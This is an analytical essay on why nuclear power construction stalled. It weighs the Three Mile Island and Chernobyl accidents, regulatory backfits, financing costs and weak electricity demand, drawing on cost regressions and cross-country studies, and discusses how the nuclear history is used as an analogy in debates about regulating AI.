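# What stalled nuclear power: accidents, regulation or construction costs?

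## The three explanations and how to tell them apart

Utilities in the United States, Western Europe and Japan ordered many nuclear power plants in the 1960s and early 1970s. In most Western countries, they then largely stopped. American utilities ordered no reactors for about thirty years after 1978, and they cancelled every one ordered between 1974 and 1978. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of countries that turn down useful technologies, lists only two completed American reactors on which construction began after 1978, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The United States still gets about a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power, mostly from plants that are decades old.

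Worldwide, builders started more than forty reactors in 1976, the peak year, but only a handful a year through the 1990s. The decline varied by country. West Germany started no new reactors after 1982, and Italy had shut all four of its plants by 1990. France kept building for longer and now gets about 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, while China and India are each building ten or more reactors. Any explanation has to account for these differences between countries as well as the general decline.

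Most people who try to explain the slowdown blame one of three causes. Some say that the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 turned the public and politicians against nuclear power. Others say that safety regulation became so demanding, and changed so often, that new plants became unprofitable. A third group says that construction costs rose for other reasons, including poor management, over-ambitious designs, higher wages and high interest rates. The debate was still going on in 2026, when ProPublica reported that some experts attributed the slow American build-out to the difficulty of financing a multibillion-dollar project and to uncertainty over nuclear fuel and its disposal, while a growing group of industry voices and advocates of deregulation blamed overcautious regulators.

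### How the causes connect

An accident can stop utilities from building reactors in two ways. It may deter them directly, because their boards fear protests, lawsuits or the loss of their investment. Or it may lead regulators to tighten the rules, which may make the next plant slower and more expensive to build. Costs can also rise with no accident or new rule, when a contractor manages a site badly or interest rates go up. Whatever raises the cost, the utility sees the same result, a plant that costs more than the alternatives.

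Suppose a utility cancels a half-built reactor in 1982 and tells its shareholders that the cost had doubled. Some of the increase came from new safety requirements after Three Mile Island, some from the two years those changes added to the schedule when interest rates were high, and some from a contractor who poured concrete before the engineers had finished the drawings. A historian could correctly attribute the cancellation to accidents, regulation or construction costs.

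The regulation and cost explanations partly overlap. Regulators seldom refused a licence outright, so regulation stopped reactors mainly by making them expensive, and evidence that high costs killed a project is not evidence against regulation as the cause. Separating the two requires estimating how much costs would have risen if the rules had stayed the same. The accident explanation needs a similar test, since regulators were already tightening the rules before 1979 and might have continued without an accident. Some of the new rules also resulted from design choices, because utilities moved quickly to much larger reactors in the late 1960s, which raised safety questions that regulators then had to settle.

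Politics sometimes stopped nuclear power directly, without first raising its costs. Italians voted against it by large majorities in a 1987 referendum, the year after Chernobyl, and the government closed the existing plants. Construction costs can't easily explain the closure of working reactors, because the owners have already paid to build them.

Weak demand for electricity complicates the comparison, because it is separate from all three explanations but can look like any of them. In *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation*, the pseudonymous transhumanist_atom_understander (2026) finds that regulation, competition from natural gas and stagnant demand are easy to list as causes but hard to rank. French reactors, for example, ran at an average of 61 percent of capacity in 1988, which gave France little reason to build more, whatever the state of its regulation. A study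 that leaves out demand may attribute a fall in reactor orders to an accident or a rule when slower growth in demand would have caused it anyway.

### The two accidents

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from one of its two reactors. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held in nearly all of the radioactive material, and the accident caused no immediate deaths.

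The Chernobyl accident, in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, was far worse. The reactor was unstable at low power, and during a low-power test it surged out of control. Explosions and fire spread radioactive material across much of Europe. About thirty workers and firefighters died within months, and estimates of premature deaths from radiation range from hundreds to tens of thousands, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a Washington think tank.

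Three Mile Island was an American reactor of a common Western type, so the accident there exposed specific faults that the American regulator could correct in similar plants. Western utilities had no power reactors of the Chernobyl design, so if Chernobyl reduced orders in the West, it probably did so more through public opinion and politics than through engineering rules.

According to the forum essay *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, American support for building nuclear plants fell from about 60 percent before the Three Mile Island accident to about 45 percent immediately afterwards, while opposition rose from about 30 percent to about 45 percent. President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry, and its report led to a reorganisation of the regulator. This shows that the public and the government reacted to the accident, but not how many reactors utilities would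 have ordered without it.

### The regulators and the backfit

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power in the United States. Critics thought the two duties incompatible, and in 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened the following January. Each agency in turn wrote the safety rules, reviewed designs, issued licences and inspected plants. In that period a utility needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, so it had to spend most of the money before getting final approval.

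A backfit is a new safety requirement that the regulator imposes on a plant that is already licensed, under construction or operating. Its cost depends on timing. A rule that calls for more distance between electrical cables adds little to the cost of a plant that hasn't been built. In a half-built plant, crews may have to tear out finished work and engineers may have to redraw and recheck everything around it, while the utility keeps paying interest and much of its workforce. For this reason, AI Impacts considers rule changes during construction especially damaging. It is unsure why the American rules developed as they did, but suggests that the NRC may have had no incentive to see plants built, or that opponents of nuclear power may have pursued delay as a strategy.

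The American government is now acting on the regulation explanation. ProPublica reported that executive orders President Trump signed in 2025 require the NRC to shrink its staff, approve reactors faster and rewrite many of its safety rules. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* argues that the 2025 orders have eroded the independence the agency had had since its founding.

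### Four dates in a reactor's life

Much of the disagreement about timing comes from counting different events. A utility orders a reactor, and some years later builders start construction, usually with the first concrete for the reactor building. Operators then connect the plant to the grid, unless the owner cancels it at some point before that.

A reactor order marks the decision to build. The start of construction confirms that decision because it commits serious money, and it is the nearest substitute for an order where a state plans its own reactors and doesn't buy them commercially. Both are better evidence of a decision to build than a licence is. As transhumanist_atom_understander notes, the NRC licensed fourteen reactors for construction during the hoped-for "nuclear renaissance" of the 2000s, and utilities completed two of them.

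Reactors connect to the grid long after their buyers decide to build them, so connection dates are a poor guide to what buyers thought at the time. The extreme American case is the second reactor at Watts Bar in Tennessee. Its owner began construction in 1973, suspended it in 1985, resumed in 2007 and connected the reactor to the grid in 2016. Measured by grid connections, American nuclear power grew strongly through the 1980s, after Three Mile Island, even though orders had begun to slump in the mid-1970s, well before the accident.

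Cancellation is a separate decision that applies to plants in progress, meaning reactors on order or under construction when an accident or rule change occurs. An owner deciding whether to cancel must compare the money still to be spent with the value of the finished plant, whereas a buyer who has not yet ordered can decide against a plant at no cost. An accident might therefore stop new orders but have no effect on most half-built plants, or only delay them. Local opposition could stop even a finished plant, as it did at Shoreham on Long Island, which never entered commercial service.

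### What "cost" means

Overnight cost is what a plant would cost if its owner could build it instantly, with no interest on borrowed money. It covers materials, equipment, labour and engineering, and analysts usually give it in dollars per kilowatt of capacity. They can use it to compare plants that took different lengths of time to build.

Real plants take years, and the owner pays for the money long before there is any electricity to sell. That financing cost is interest during construction. Take a plant with an overnight cost of $4,000 per kilowatt, which the owner pays in equal instalments at the end of each year, at 10 percent interest. Over five years each instalment is $800. The first earns interest for four years, the next for three, and so on down to the last, which earns none:

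800 × (1.1⁴ + 1.1³ + 1.1² + 1.1 + 1) ≈ $4,880

Over twelve years, the instalments shrink to about $333 each, but the early ones accrue interest for up to eleven years, bringing the total to about $7,130. The owner owes 46 percent more for the same plant with the same overnight cost. At 5 percent interest, the twelve-year plant would come to about $5,310, so most of the increase comes from the combination of delay and high interest rates.

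Total costs include this extra financing cost, but overnight costs don't. Total costs alone, however, don't show whether a backfit, a strike, a shortage of cash or bad planning caused the delay. Delay also raises overnight costs, because supervisors, security staff and rented cranes cost money for every extra month on site. American prices roughly doubled during the 1970s, so comparing construction costs without adjusting for inflation makes any rise look much steeper than it was.

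For change over time, economists often use the learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls with each doubling of cumulative capacity. If unit cost varies as cumulative capacity to the power −b, then a doubling multiplies cost by 2^(−b), and

LR = 100(1 − 2^(−b))

The learning rate is about 20 percent with b = 0.32 and about −20 percent with b = −0.26, so each doubling cuts the cost by a fifth in the first case and raises it by a fifth in the second. Because the formula gives only the net result, the rate can be negative even if builders became steadily more efficient. Safety requirements, plant size or wages may have raised costs by more than the efficiency gains lowered them.

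### The analogy in debates about AI

Writers on artificial intelligence draw different lessons from this history, and which lesson they draw depends on which link of the chain they trust.

One lesson is that an accident would bring a backlash, so people who want AI to flourish should want to prevent accidents. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) makes this argument clearly. It blames public reaction after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl for stalling nuclear power, citing an estimate that Three Mile Island was associated with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide, and warns that one large AI disaster could stall AI in the same way. The full text, on the website Just Security, supports light oversight, including government tests of advanced models and a central system for reporting incidents, and opposes heavy-handed rules. Egan, Michaels and Withers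 (2025) repeat the comparison in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a longer CNAS report.

The forum post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues that after Three Mile Island, activists won regulation that made new American plants uneconomic, and that a disaster the public could blame on an AI company would have a similar result. One reader thought even the title was too confident, and *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* gives stronger grounds for doubt. It agrees that the accident changed public opinion, but attributes the slowdown of the 1980s largely, and perhaps entirely, to economic trends and regulation that came before it. If that is right, the accident is weak evidence about how public fear affects an industry, though it is still good evidence about the fear itself.

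The opposite lesson is that regulation killed nuclear power and could do the same to AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen came close to saying this in *Marc Andreessen* (2026), a February episode of the podcast The a16z Show. He blamed slow productivity growth since the 1970s chiefly on regulation, gave nuclear power as his first example of something Americans had decided they did not want, and complained that the law forbids an AI doctor. ProPublica points out that he has investments in nuclear energy. *US can't compete in AI age without more energy sources* (2026), an Iron Mountain Daily News editorial from the same month, instead uses the history to argue for looser nuclear rules so that the country can power its AI industry. It compares the cost of 1960s plants, about $1,500 per kilowatt in today's money, with a present cost six times as high. That comparison cannot show that regulation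 caused the increase, because wages, designs and the supply of experienced builders also changed over those sixty years.

Other writers in 2026 treated nuclear regulation as a model for AI. In October a former OpenAI safety lead said that AI companies should release their most advanced models only with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Later that month Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, urged AI companies to regulate themselves as the nuclear industry had done, arguing that recklessness by any one of them could harm the rest.

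Some people on AI policy forums object that "regulation killed nuclear power, so do not repeat it with AI" is too crude to guide anyone. Even those who blame regulation for much of the harm accept that it was not the only cause. AI may also not stall in the same way. For that to happen, rules would have to keep changing while companies trained their models, forcing them to stop partway, until AI could no longer compete with human labour. Engineers would also have to disperse and lose their skills, so that lifting the rules would not revive the industry. Such a loss of skills is plausible for reactors, because a country that stops building them for a generation loses its experienced welders, suppliers and site managers. It is much less obvious for software, and people who want an example of regulation holding back progress may find a closer one in vaccine testing.

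## Did Three Mile Island and Chernobyl stop new reactors?

American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, and they later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The accident cannot explain the earlier decline in orders, but it might explain why utilities abandoned so many half-built plants afterwards and why orders did not return.

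The energy researchers Nathan Hultman and Jonathan Koomey have argued against blaming the Three Mile Island accident. *Three Mile Island* (2013), their article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Their longer post setting out the data, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...* (2011), also found that utilities eventually cancelled more than half of the reactors they ordered. The 40 percent figure shows that the industry was in trouble before 1979, but not what caused the other 60 percent of cancellations.

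### Why the orders dried up

Weak demand is probably the best of their alternative explanations. From about 1960 to the early 1970s, American electricity consumption grew by about 7 percent a year, enough to double every ten years. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to about 3 percent. A utility that planned in 1973 for ten more years of 7 percent growth but got 3 percent would have ended up selling about a third less electricity than it expected.

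Utilities normally keep some spare capacity, measured by the reserve margin, which is the percentage by which installed capacity exceeds peak demand. They usually aim for 15 to 20 percent. Koomey and Hultman found that American utilities met this target from 1966 to 1973, but the margin jumped to 27 percent in 1974 and 35 percent in 1975, then stayed between 30 and 41 percent until at least 1984. Official forecasters also greatly overestimated demand. According to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016), the AEC projected in 1974 that the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. About 500 would have met average consumption in 2016.

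Koomey and Hultman also point to interest rates, which peaked near 20 percent between 1979 and 1981, and to the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, which opened power generation to companies other than utilities. Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner whom they quote, blames this law for ending nuclear construction. In a competitive market, investors bore the risk of cost overruns and cancelled plants, which utilities had previously passed on to customers.

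Weak demand fits the timing of the collapse in orders well. Spare capacity jumped in 1974, and utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered from about that time on. Interest rates peaked after the last order. Competition grew later still, since independent companies' output fell from 108 billion kilowatt-hours in 1970 to 71 billion in 1979, and reached almost 400 billion only in 1995. High interest rates and competition are better explanations of why orders did not recover in the 1980s than of why they stopped. The same is true of the accident, which may have helped to keep orders at zero, although utilities with so much spare capacity had little reason to order reactors anyway.

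### Plants in progress

The accident more clearly affected plants already under construction. Koomey and Hultman accept that the new safety rules raised the cost of these plants and delayed some of them, but don't estimate by how much. In their data, the fastest plants begun between 1966 and 1972 took about five years to build. That minimum rose substantially for plants begun in 1973, peaked for those begun in 1974, and then fell. Plants from those two years may have been just far enough along in 1979 for changes to be especially disruptive, whereas builders could adapt later plants more easily.

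They call this evidence suggestive but not conclusive. The same plants were also half-built when interest rates peaked and utilities found they had too much capacity. Some utilities deliberately slowed construction because they did not yet need the power.

*The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) puts much more weight on the accident. Poberejsky and Gex point out that utilities cancelled 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, but only three before the accident. This is a fair reply to the 40 percent figure, which counts a reactor that existed only on paper the same as one on which the owner had spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Even so, the rise in cancellations coincided with record interest rates and large reserve margins as well as with the new rules. Utilities also had more half-built reactors to cancel in 1980 than in 1974, because many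 of those ordered in the early 1970s were under construction by then.

Poberejsky and Gex use a synthetic control to estimate what the United States would have built without the Three Mile Island accident. This method combines other countries into a weighted average that tracks the United States before 1979, then attributes any later gap between the two to the accident. They conclude that the country would have about 200 more reactors today. But the gap also reflects everything else that set the United States apart after 1979, including new competition in power generation and the fact that utilities had already stopped ordering reactors. Their estimate that reactors would be about three times as powerful without the accident is hard to believe, because no country has built reactors of anything like that size, even where the accident did little to slow construction.

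### The break in 1986

Worldwide, Chernobyl seems more likely than Three Mile Island to have held back new reactors. Scientific American reports that about twenty new reactors came online each year in the fifteen years before Chernobyl, but that five years after it the average was four a year.

The most detailed study of this break is a preliminary draft by three economists. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, took the 34 countries in their data that have ever built a nuclear plant and counted how many operating reactors each one gained or lost every year. Their basic comparison is

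growth in operating reactors = β × (1 after Chernobyl, 0 before) + a constant for each country + controls

where β is the change in yearly growth after the accident. They found that each country added between 0.3 and 0.7 fewer reactors a year after Chernobyl, depending on whether they controlled for income or for each country's long-run trend. That is a large fall, since the average country gained only about 0.2 reactors a year over the whole period. In the fifteen countries that were democracies in 1985, the fall was between 0.7 and 1.2 reactors a year. In the other nineteen it was between zero and 0.3.

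In the paper's chart for the United States, the number of operating reactors rises steeply through the early 1980s, despite Three Mile Island, and levels off after Chernobyl. *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concludes from the paper that Chernobyl ended nuclear construction in the United States. That has to be wrong, because by 1986 utilities had ordered no reactors for eight years and regulators had issued no construction permits for about seven. The American reactors that opened in the 1980s came from orders placed by 1973. Once utilities had finished or cancelled nearly all of those, the total would have levelled off with or without Chernobyl.

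The second reactor at Watts Bar is the extreme case of this lag. Its owner began construction thirteen years before the Chernobyl accident, but the reactor appears as growth in a count of operating reactors thirty years after it.

In countries that were still ordering reactors, the fall in new reactors came so soon after Chernobyl that it is hard to explain simply by governments deciding to stop building them. If reactors take at least five years to build, a government that decided in May 1986 never to start another would still have been opening reactors in 1991. Makarin and colleagues found a sharp drop immediately after the accident. Either earlier decisions caused that drop, or Chernobyl held up plants that were already close to completion. In an earlier version of the research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (2023), Qian attributes the fall to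 longer construction delays in democracies. Delays could explain such an immediate drop, but they would mean that Chernobyl made many reactors late, not that it stopped governments and utilities from ordering them.

A before-and-after comparison also picks up anything else that changed. Saudi Arabia sharply increased its oil production in 1985, and the price of oil collapsed shortly before the Chernobyl accident, which made nuclear power less attractive. After 1986, old reactors closed, and Germany shut down reactors following the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Both reduced growth in the number of operating reactors. Democracies had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985 and had done most of the building in the 1970s, so their growth had more room to fall when that boom ended, whatever the cause.

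### Donations and votes

Makarin and colleagues think democracies cut back more because fossil-fuel companies used the public's fear of nuclear accidents to lobby against a competitor. They compared 381 fossil-fuel firms that gave money to American political campaigns with other donors. In the election cycle of the accident, the fossil-fuel firms' donations rose by about 40 percent relative to other firms' donations, and they were about 49 percent higher over the following decade. Both estimates are only weakly statistically significant. Most of the increase seems to have come from firms that had not been giving, since donations by existing donors did not clearly grow.

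They also examined how members of Congress voted on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. In periods when members received more fossil-fuel money, they tended to cast fewer anti-nuclear votes before Chernobyl but more after it. The change was concentrated in close votes. In Britain, Labour members of parliament sponsored by mining unions gave more anti-nuclear speeches after the accident. Members sponsored by other unions did not, which makes it less likely that the mining-union members were following a general shift in the labour movement.

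This is good evidence that Chernobyl changed the politics of nuclear power. It is weaker evidence that lobbying changed how members of Congress voted, because companies may give to politicians who are already moving toward their position, and the fall in oil prices gave fossil-fuel firms another reason to spend more on politics. The evidence that those votes stopped new reactors is weaker still, because Congress could make it harder to run existing plants and discourage future ones, but American utilities had no new orders in 1986 for it to stop.

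### What construction starts show

Construction starts, which come much closer to the decision to build, began to fall before either accident. The German research institute DIW Berlin dates the decline to 1975, though in some other counts, starts peaked in 1976.

*Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) analyses reactor construction starts in 31 countries between 1965 and 2009. It relates the capacity each country began building each year to the country's starts and energy consumption the year before, then tests whether starts were unusually low after each accident. Worldwide, Three Mile Island had no detectable effect, while Chernobyl had a clear negative effect. After allowing for energy consumption and earlier starts, Csereklyei found a lasting drop below the long-run average from 1986, the year of Chernobyl, but also a possible decline beginning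 about ten years earlier, in 1976 or 1977.

The size of that break is uncertain. Csereklyei's main estimate is a coefficient of −0.82 on the logarithm of new capacity, which Csereklyei interprets as an 82 percent difference. The correct conversion is a fall of about 56 percent, because e^(−0.82) ≈ 0.44. When the model allows for a steady downward trend, the coefficient shrinks to −0.54, a fall of about 42 percent. Even these percentages are rough, because most countries started no reactors in most years, and a logarithmic scale is poorly suited to jumps from zero to a thousand megawatts.

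The method also makes it too easy to find effects. Csereklyei let the impact of each accident last for a different time in each country, ran 30,504 regressions per country and kept the combination that fitted best. Some of the results are absurd, as Csereklyei acknowledges. One suggests that a 1969 accident at Lucens, a small experimental reactor in Switzerland, held back construction in China for decades. By the mid-1980s, France already got 65 to 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power and had little need for more, which could explain the apparently strong effect of Chernobyl there.

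In the United States, the pattern is the reverse of the one in the chart of operating reactors. Csereklyei found a very large effect of Three Mile Island, lasting until the data end in 2009, and no effect of Chernobyl. The Three Mile Island estimate cannot separate the effect of the accident from everything else that kept American utilities from building over those thirty years. The data also leave out plants that owners abandoned during construction after the accident, so they understate how much building was under way before it. Still, Chernobyl could hardly have had much effect on American construction starts, because there were already none by then.

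Csereklyei also tested interest rates and inflation, and found no significant effect on construction in the United States or in the four other countries with enough data. This counts somewhat against Koomey and Hultman's emphasis on interest rates. The 20 percent peak they cite was a nominal rate during double-digit inflation, while Csereklyei used real rates, which subtract inflation. But five countries are too few to rule out an effect, and interest rates could have raised the cost of plants already under construction without changing the number of new starts.

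### The 72 and 90 percent figures

Writers on AI have quoted much larger effects. The CNAS commentary in Just Security links Three Mile Island to a 72 percent fall in construction and reports that countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before. It doesn't name the statistical analysis behind these numbers. The most likely source is the work of the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, though the match is not certain.

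*Splitting Atoms* (Fuhrmann, 2011) studied 123 countries between 1965 and 2000 and concluded that major accidents substantially reduced the probability of reactor construction, especially in democracies and in countries that had not already invested in nuclear power. According to Csereklyei, the version Fuhrmann published in 2012 found significant effects for both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. It used a logit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

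If the figures do come from a model of this kind, "72 percent decline in construction" is misleading. A 72 percent reduction would lower a country's chance of starting a reactor in a given year from, say, 10 percent to 2.8 percent. The number of reactors started could fall by much more or much less, because a yes-or-no model treats a country that starts one reactor the same as one that starts six.

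Fuhrmann and Csereklyei therefore agree about Chernobyl but disagree about whether Three Mile Island had a worldwide effect. This may be partly because Fuhrmann included many countries that never built a reactor, while Csereklyei looked at those that did and adjusted for how much each had been building the year before. The adjustment matters because construction starts were already falling by 1977, so a simple comparison of the years before and after 1979 would show a decline even if the accident had no effect.

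A later study, *Failing the formative phase* (Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell, 2021), casts doubt on Fuhrmann's claim that accidents put off newcomers in particular. It examined when 79 countries connected their first sizable commercial reactor between 1950 and 2018 and found that accidents played only a minor role. Countries were more likely to get a first reactor if they had large economies, fast-growing electricity demand, a dependence on imported energy and close ties to a reactor-exporting country. By the early 1990s, few countries without nuclear power still met these conditions, which is a plausible reason other than fear for the lack of newcomers. But because the study used grid connections, it is not well suited to detecting a sudden change in decisions after an accident.

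### Public opinion

Both accidents turned people against nuclear power. American support fell after Three Mile Island and partly recovered within a few months, but it fell again after an official report on the accident brought a second wave of news coverage, according to *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*. Just Security notes that by 1984, nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed expanding nuclear power. There is less polling from around Chernobyl. Makarin and colleagues cite a Finnish survey in which positive views of nuclear power fell from 35 to 22 percent after the accident and negative views rose from 32 to 44 percent.

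Other events had already damaged the American industry's reputation. Koomey and Hultman mention a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama and three General Electric engineers who left to join anti-nuclear groups. Most Americans still supported building nuclear plants just before Three Mile Island, but by then utilities had almost stopped ordering them, so public hostility can hardly have caused the collapse in orders. It could have discouraged a recovery in the 1980s, but no one can observe how many reactors utilities would have ordered if the public had remained supportive.

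Public opinion also had very different effects across countries. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* reports that support for nuclear power was similar in France, West Germany, Finland and the United States, yet opponents failed to stop construction in France and largely succeeded in the other three. The essay suggests that the French anti-nuclear movement lacked allies, whereas the German one had the Green Party and the American one had ties to environmental and anti-weapons groups.

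In Sweden, Three Mile Island changed policy much more than it changed the number of reactors. After the accident, the government called a referendum that led to a decision to phase out nuclear power by 2010. The political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, as summarised by Csereklyei, concluded that there would have been no referendum without the accident. But the government then allowed new plants to load fuel and further ones to go ahead. After Chernobyl, the governing coalition did not speed up the phase-out despite intense public pressure, and about two-thirds of the country's reactors were still running at the end of 2010.

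## How much did regulation raise the cost of American reactors?

American reactors begun in 1974 and 1975 cost nearly four times as much per kilowatt as those begun in 1966 and 1967, after adjusting for inflation and leaving out interest. The US Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986), which covers 75 plants, gives averages of $623 per kilowatt for the earlier group and $2,346 for the later one, in 1982 dollars. Financing and price rises during construction also added to the bill, but about three-quarters of the total increase came from the extra labour, materials and equipment used in each plant.

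New safety rules can add to all three, but so can a badly run site or an overambitious design. The rules also multiplied in the same years that reactors grew larger and took longer to build.

### Komanoff's estimate

The energy analyst Charles Komanoff made the best-known early attempt to measure the effect of regulation, in his book *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981). According to the Energy Information Administration, he studied 46 reactors that utilities completed between 1972 and 1978, nearly all of which had received construction permits between 1967 and early 1971. He subtracted interest and left out plants that manufacturers had sold at a fixed price. Because the sample ends in 1978, the Three Mile Island accident cannot have affected it. His regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, was

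cost per kilowatt = 6.41 × S^0.577 × M^−0.200 × E^−0.105 × adjustments

where S is the total capacity of the American nuclear industry, M is the size of the plant and E is the number of reactors its design firm had worked on. The adjustments add 28 percent for a plant in the Northeast, for example, and 20 percent for a cooling tower. Since 2^0.577 ≈ 1.49, each doubling of the industry raised the cost of a plant by 49 percent. Doubling the design firm's experience lowered it by only 7 percent.

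Komanoff used the size of the industry as a stand-in for regulation. He preferred it to the date of the construction permit because it fit the data better and, he thought, captured more of the social pressures behind new standards. A larger industry presumably uncovers more faults and attracts more scrutiny, so regulators tighten the rules as it grows.

Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) quotes Komanoff's count of regulatory guides, the documents in which the AEC and NRC described acceptable ways to design and build a plant. The number rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. This count doesn't show how much the guides added to costs, but Komanoff also cited an estimate from the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group with an interest in blaming regulation. It estimated that regulatory changes in the 1970s roughly doubled the labour, materials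 and equipment needed per unit of capacity and tripled the engineering.

The industry grew every year, so the regression cannot distinguish the effect of its size from that of anything else that changed steadily over the decade. The Energy Information Administration tried both industry size and a weighted count of regulations, but neither predicted costs better than the calendar date did. It used the date construction started instead, and found that overnight costs rose by about 9 percent a year for reasons connected with that date, enough to double them in eight years. But this figure combines the effects of the rules in force at the start and of whatever builders had learned by then, and the agency could not separate the two.

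Coal plants are a better comparison, because utilities built them in the same years and faced much the same inflation and wages. Komanoff (1985), in *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, reports that nuclear plants cost 1.05 times as much to build as coal plants in 1971, 1.5 times as much in 1978, and between 2 and 2.5 times as much in the 1980s. Nuclear fuel is cheaper, so a nuclear plant could cost 20 to 40 percent more to build and still break even with coal. The gap widened even though regulation was also raising the cost of coal plants, the later of which had expensive pollution controls.

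The industry disputed this at the time. In *King Coal* (1981), published in The Christian Science Monitor, a spokesman for the Atomic Industrial Forum predicted that nuclear construction costs would level off, and said that Komanoff had underestimated the cost of coal and its pollution controls. In *Two views of the comparative escalation of nuclear and coal-fired power plant costs*, Doan Phung complained that critics of nuclear power ignored rising costs throughout the economy. Comparing nuclear plants with coal plants largely deals with this objection, because coal plants faced those rising costs too. Nuclear construction costs did not level off for the plants of the 1980s.

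Regulation did not necessarily cause the whole gap. Komanoff blamed safety requirements that enlarged projects during construction, but also managers who failed to cope with them.

### Same rules, different costs

Reactors begun under the same federal rules differed widely in cost. In the Energy Information Administration data, the second reactor at Zion in Illinois and the one at Shoreham on Long Island both began construction in 1968. The Zion reactor cost $543 per kilowatt and Shoreham $3,792. Shoreham was still under construction in the 1980s, so it faced many more rule changes, but something other than the 1968 rules must explain why it was still unfinished.

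Across all the plants, a 1 percent longer construction period was associated with a 1.2 percent higher overnight cost. New rules delay a plant, and the delay exposes it to further rules issued before it is finished. Idle crews, low morale and repeated hiring also raise costs on a slow project, whatever caused the delay.

Larger reactors were part of the problem. With construction time held constant, a plant 25 percent larger cost 12 percent less per kilowatt. But it also tended to take 18 percent longer to build, and the extra time was associated with a 22 percent higher cost, which more than cancelled the saving.

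Management also affected costs, though it is less clear how. Utilities that acted as their own construction managers built plants for about 35 percent less than those that hired outside firms. Komanoff had found the reverse at six plants that utilities designed and built themselves. The agency concluded that it could not separate the cost of bad management from the cost of changing rules with its data, and that doing so would require detailed histories of individual plants.

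### Two jumps in cost

Ted Nordhaus, a co-founder of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group that supports nuclear power, puts the case against regulation more strongly in *It's the Regulation, Stupid* (2024). He argues that American costs rose in two distinct jumps, each following a major revision of the rules. He also notes that the number of rules was already growing before Three Mile Island, so the rise in costs before the accident, often cited in the regulators' defence, does not rule out regulation as a cause.

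Nordhaus dates the first jump in costs to the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971. A federal appeals court, which he misidentifies as the Supreme Court, held that the Atomic Energy Commission had to take full account of the new National Environmental Policy Act when it licensed reactors. Licensing stopped for about two years while the agency rewrote its procedures. Reactors completed under the new rules took more than two years longer to build and cost about 25 percent more than earlier ones.

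The ruling clearly caused the licensing delay. Whether it caused the 25 percent cost increase is less certain, because builders were also working on larger reactors and paying more for labour and materials in the early 1970s. That increase is also small compared with the overall trend. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* reports that costs rose by 190 percent among the 48 reactors started in or after 1967 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident. Most of that rise needs another explanation, which could include other rules.

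The second jump is much larger. Nordhaus cites a 2016 study he wrote with Jessica Lovering and Arthur Yip, which found that plants under construction at the time of the accident and finished later had median overnight costs 2.8 times the earlier level and took 2.2 times as long to build. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Roger Pielke treats this as the best-documented effect of regulation on American costs. He reasons that the difference must reflect rework and redesign, because overnight cost excludes interest.

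That conclusion goes too far. Any delay raises overnight costs, and some utilities chose to delay because they did not yet need the power. Costs had also been climbing steeply for a decade, so plants finished in the 1980s would have cost more than those finished in the 1970s if that trend had continued.

The comparison also sorts plants partly by how long they took to build. If two reactors were begun in 1970, one that took seven years would count as a plant from before the accident, while one that took thirteen would count as a plant from after it. The later group therefore contains the slow and troubled projects, including some already in trouble before 1979.

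The Institute for Progress cites an estimate that the safety changes after Three Mile Island added 10 percent to a new plant's labour cost and 15 percent to its material cost. If that is roughly right, most of the 2.8-fold increase came either from applying the rules to half-built plants or from causes other than the accident. Such backfits probably raised costs a great deal, but the estimate does not show by how much.

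### Breaking down the bill

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) asked which parts of a plant had become more expensive. Using the overnight costs of 107 American plants, they found a learning rate of −115 percent, meaning that the cost per kilowatt rose by 115 percent with each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity. This is much steeper than Komanoff's 49 percent, partly because they included the expensive plants of the 1980s and did not hold plant size, location or experience constant.

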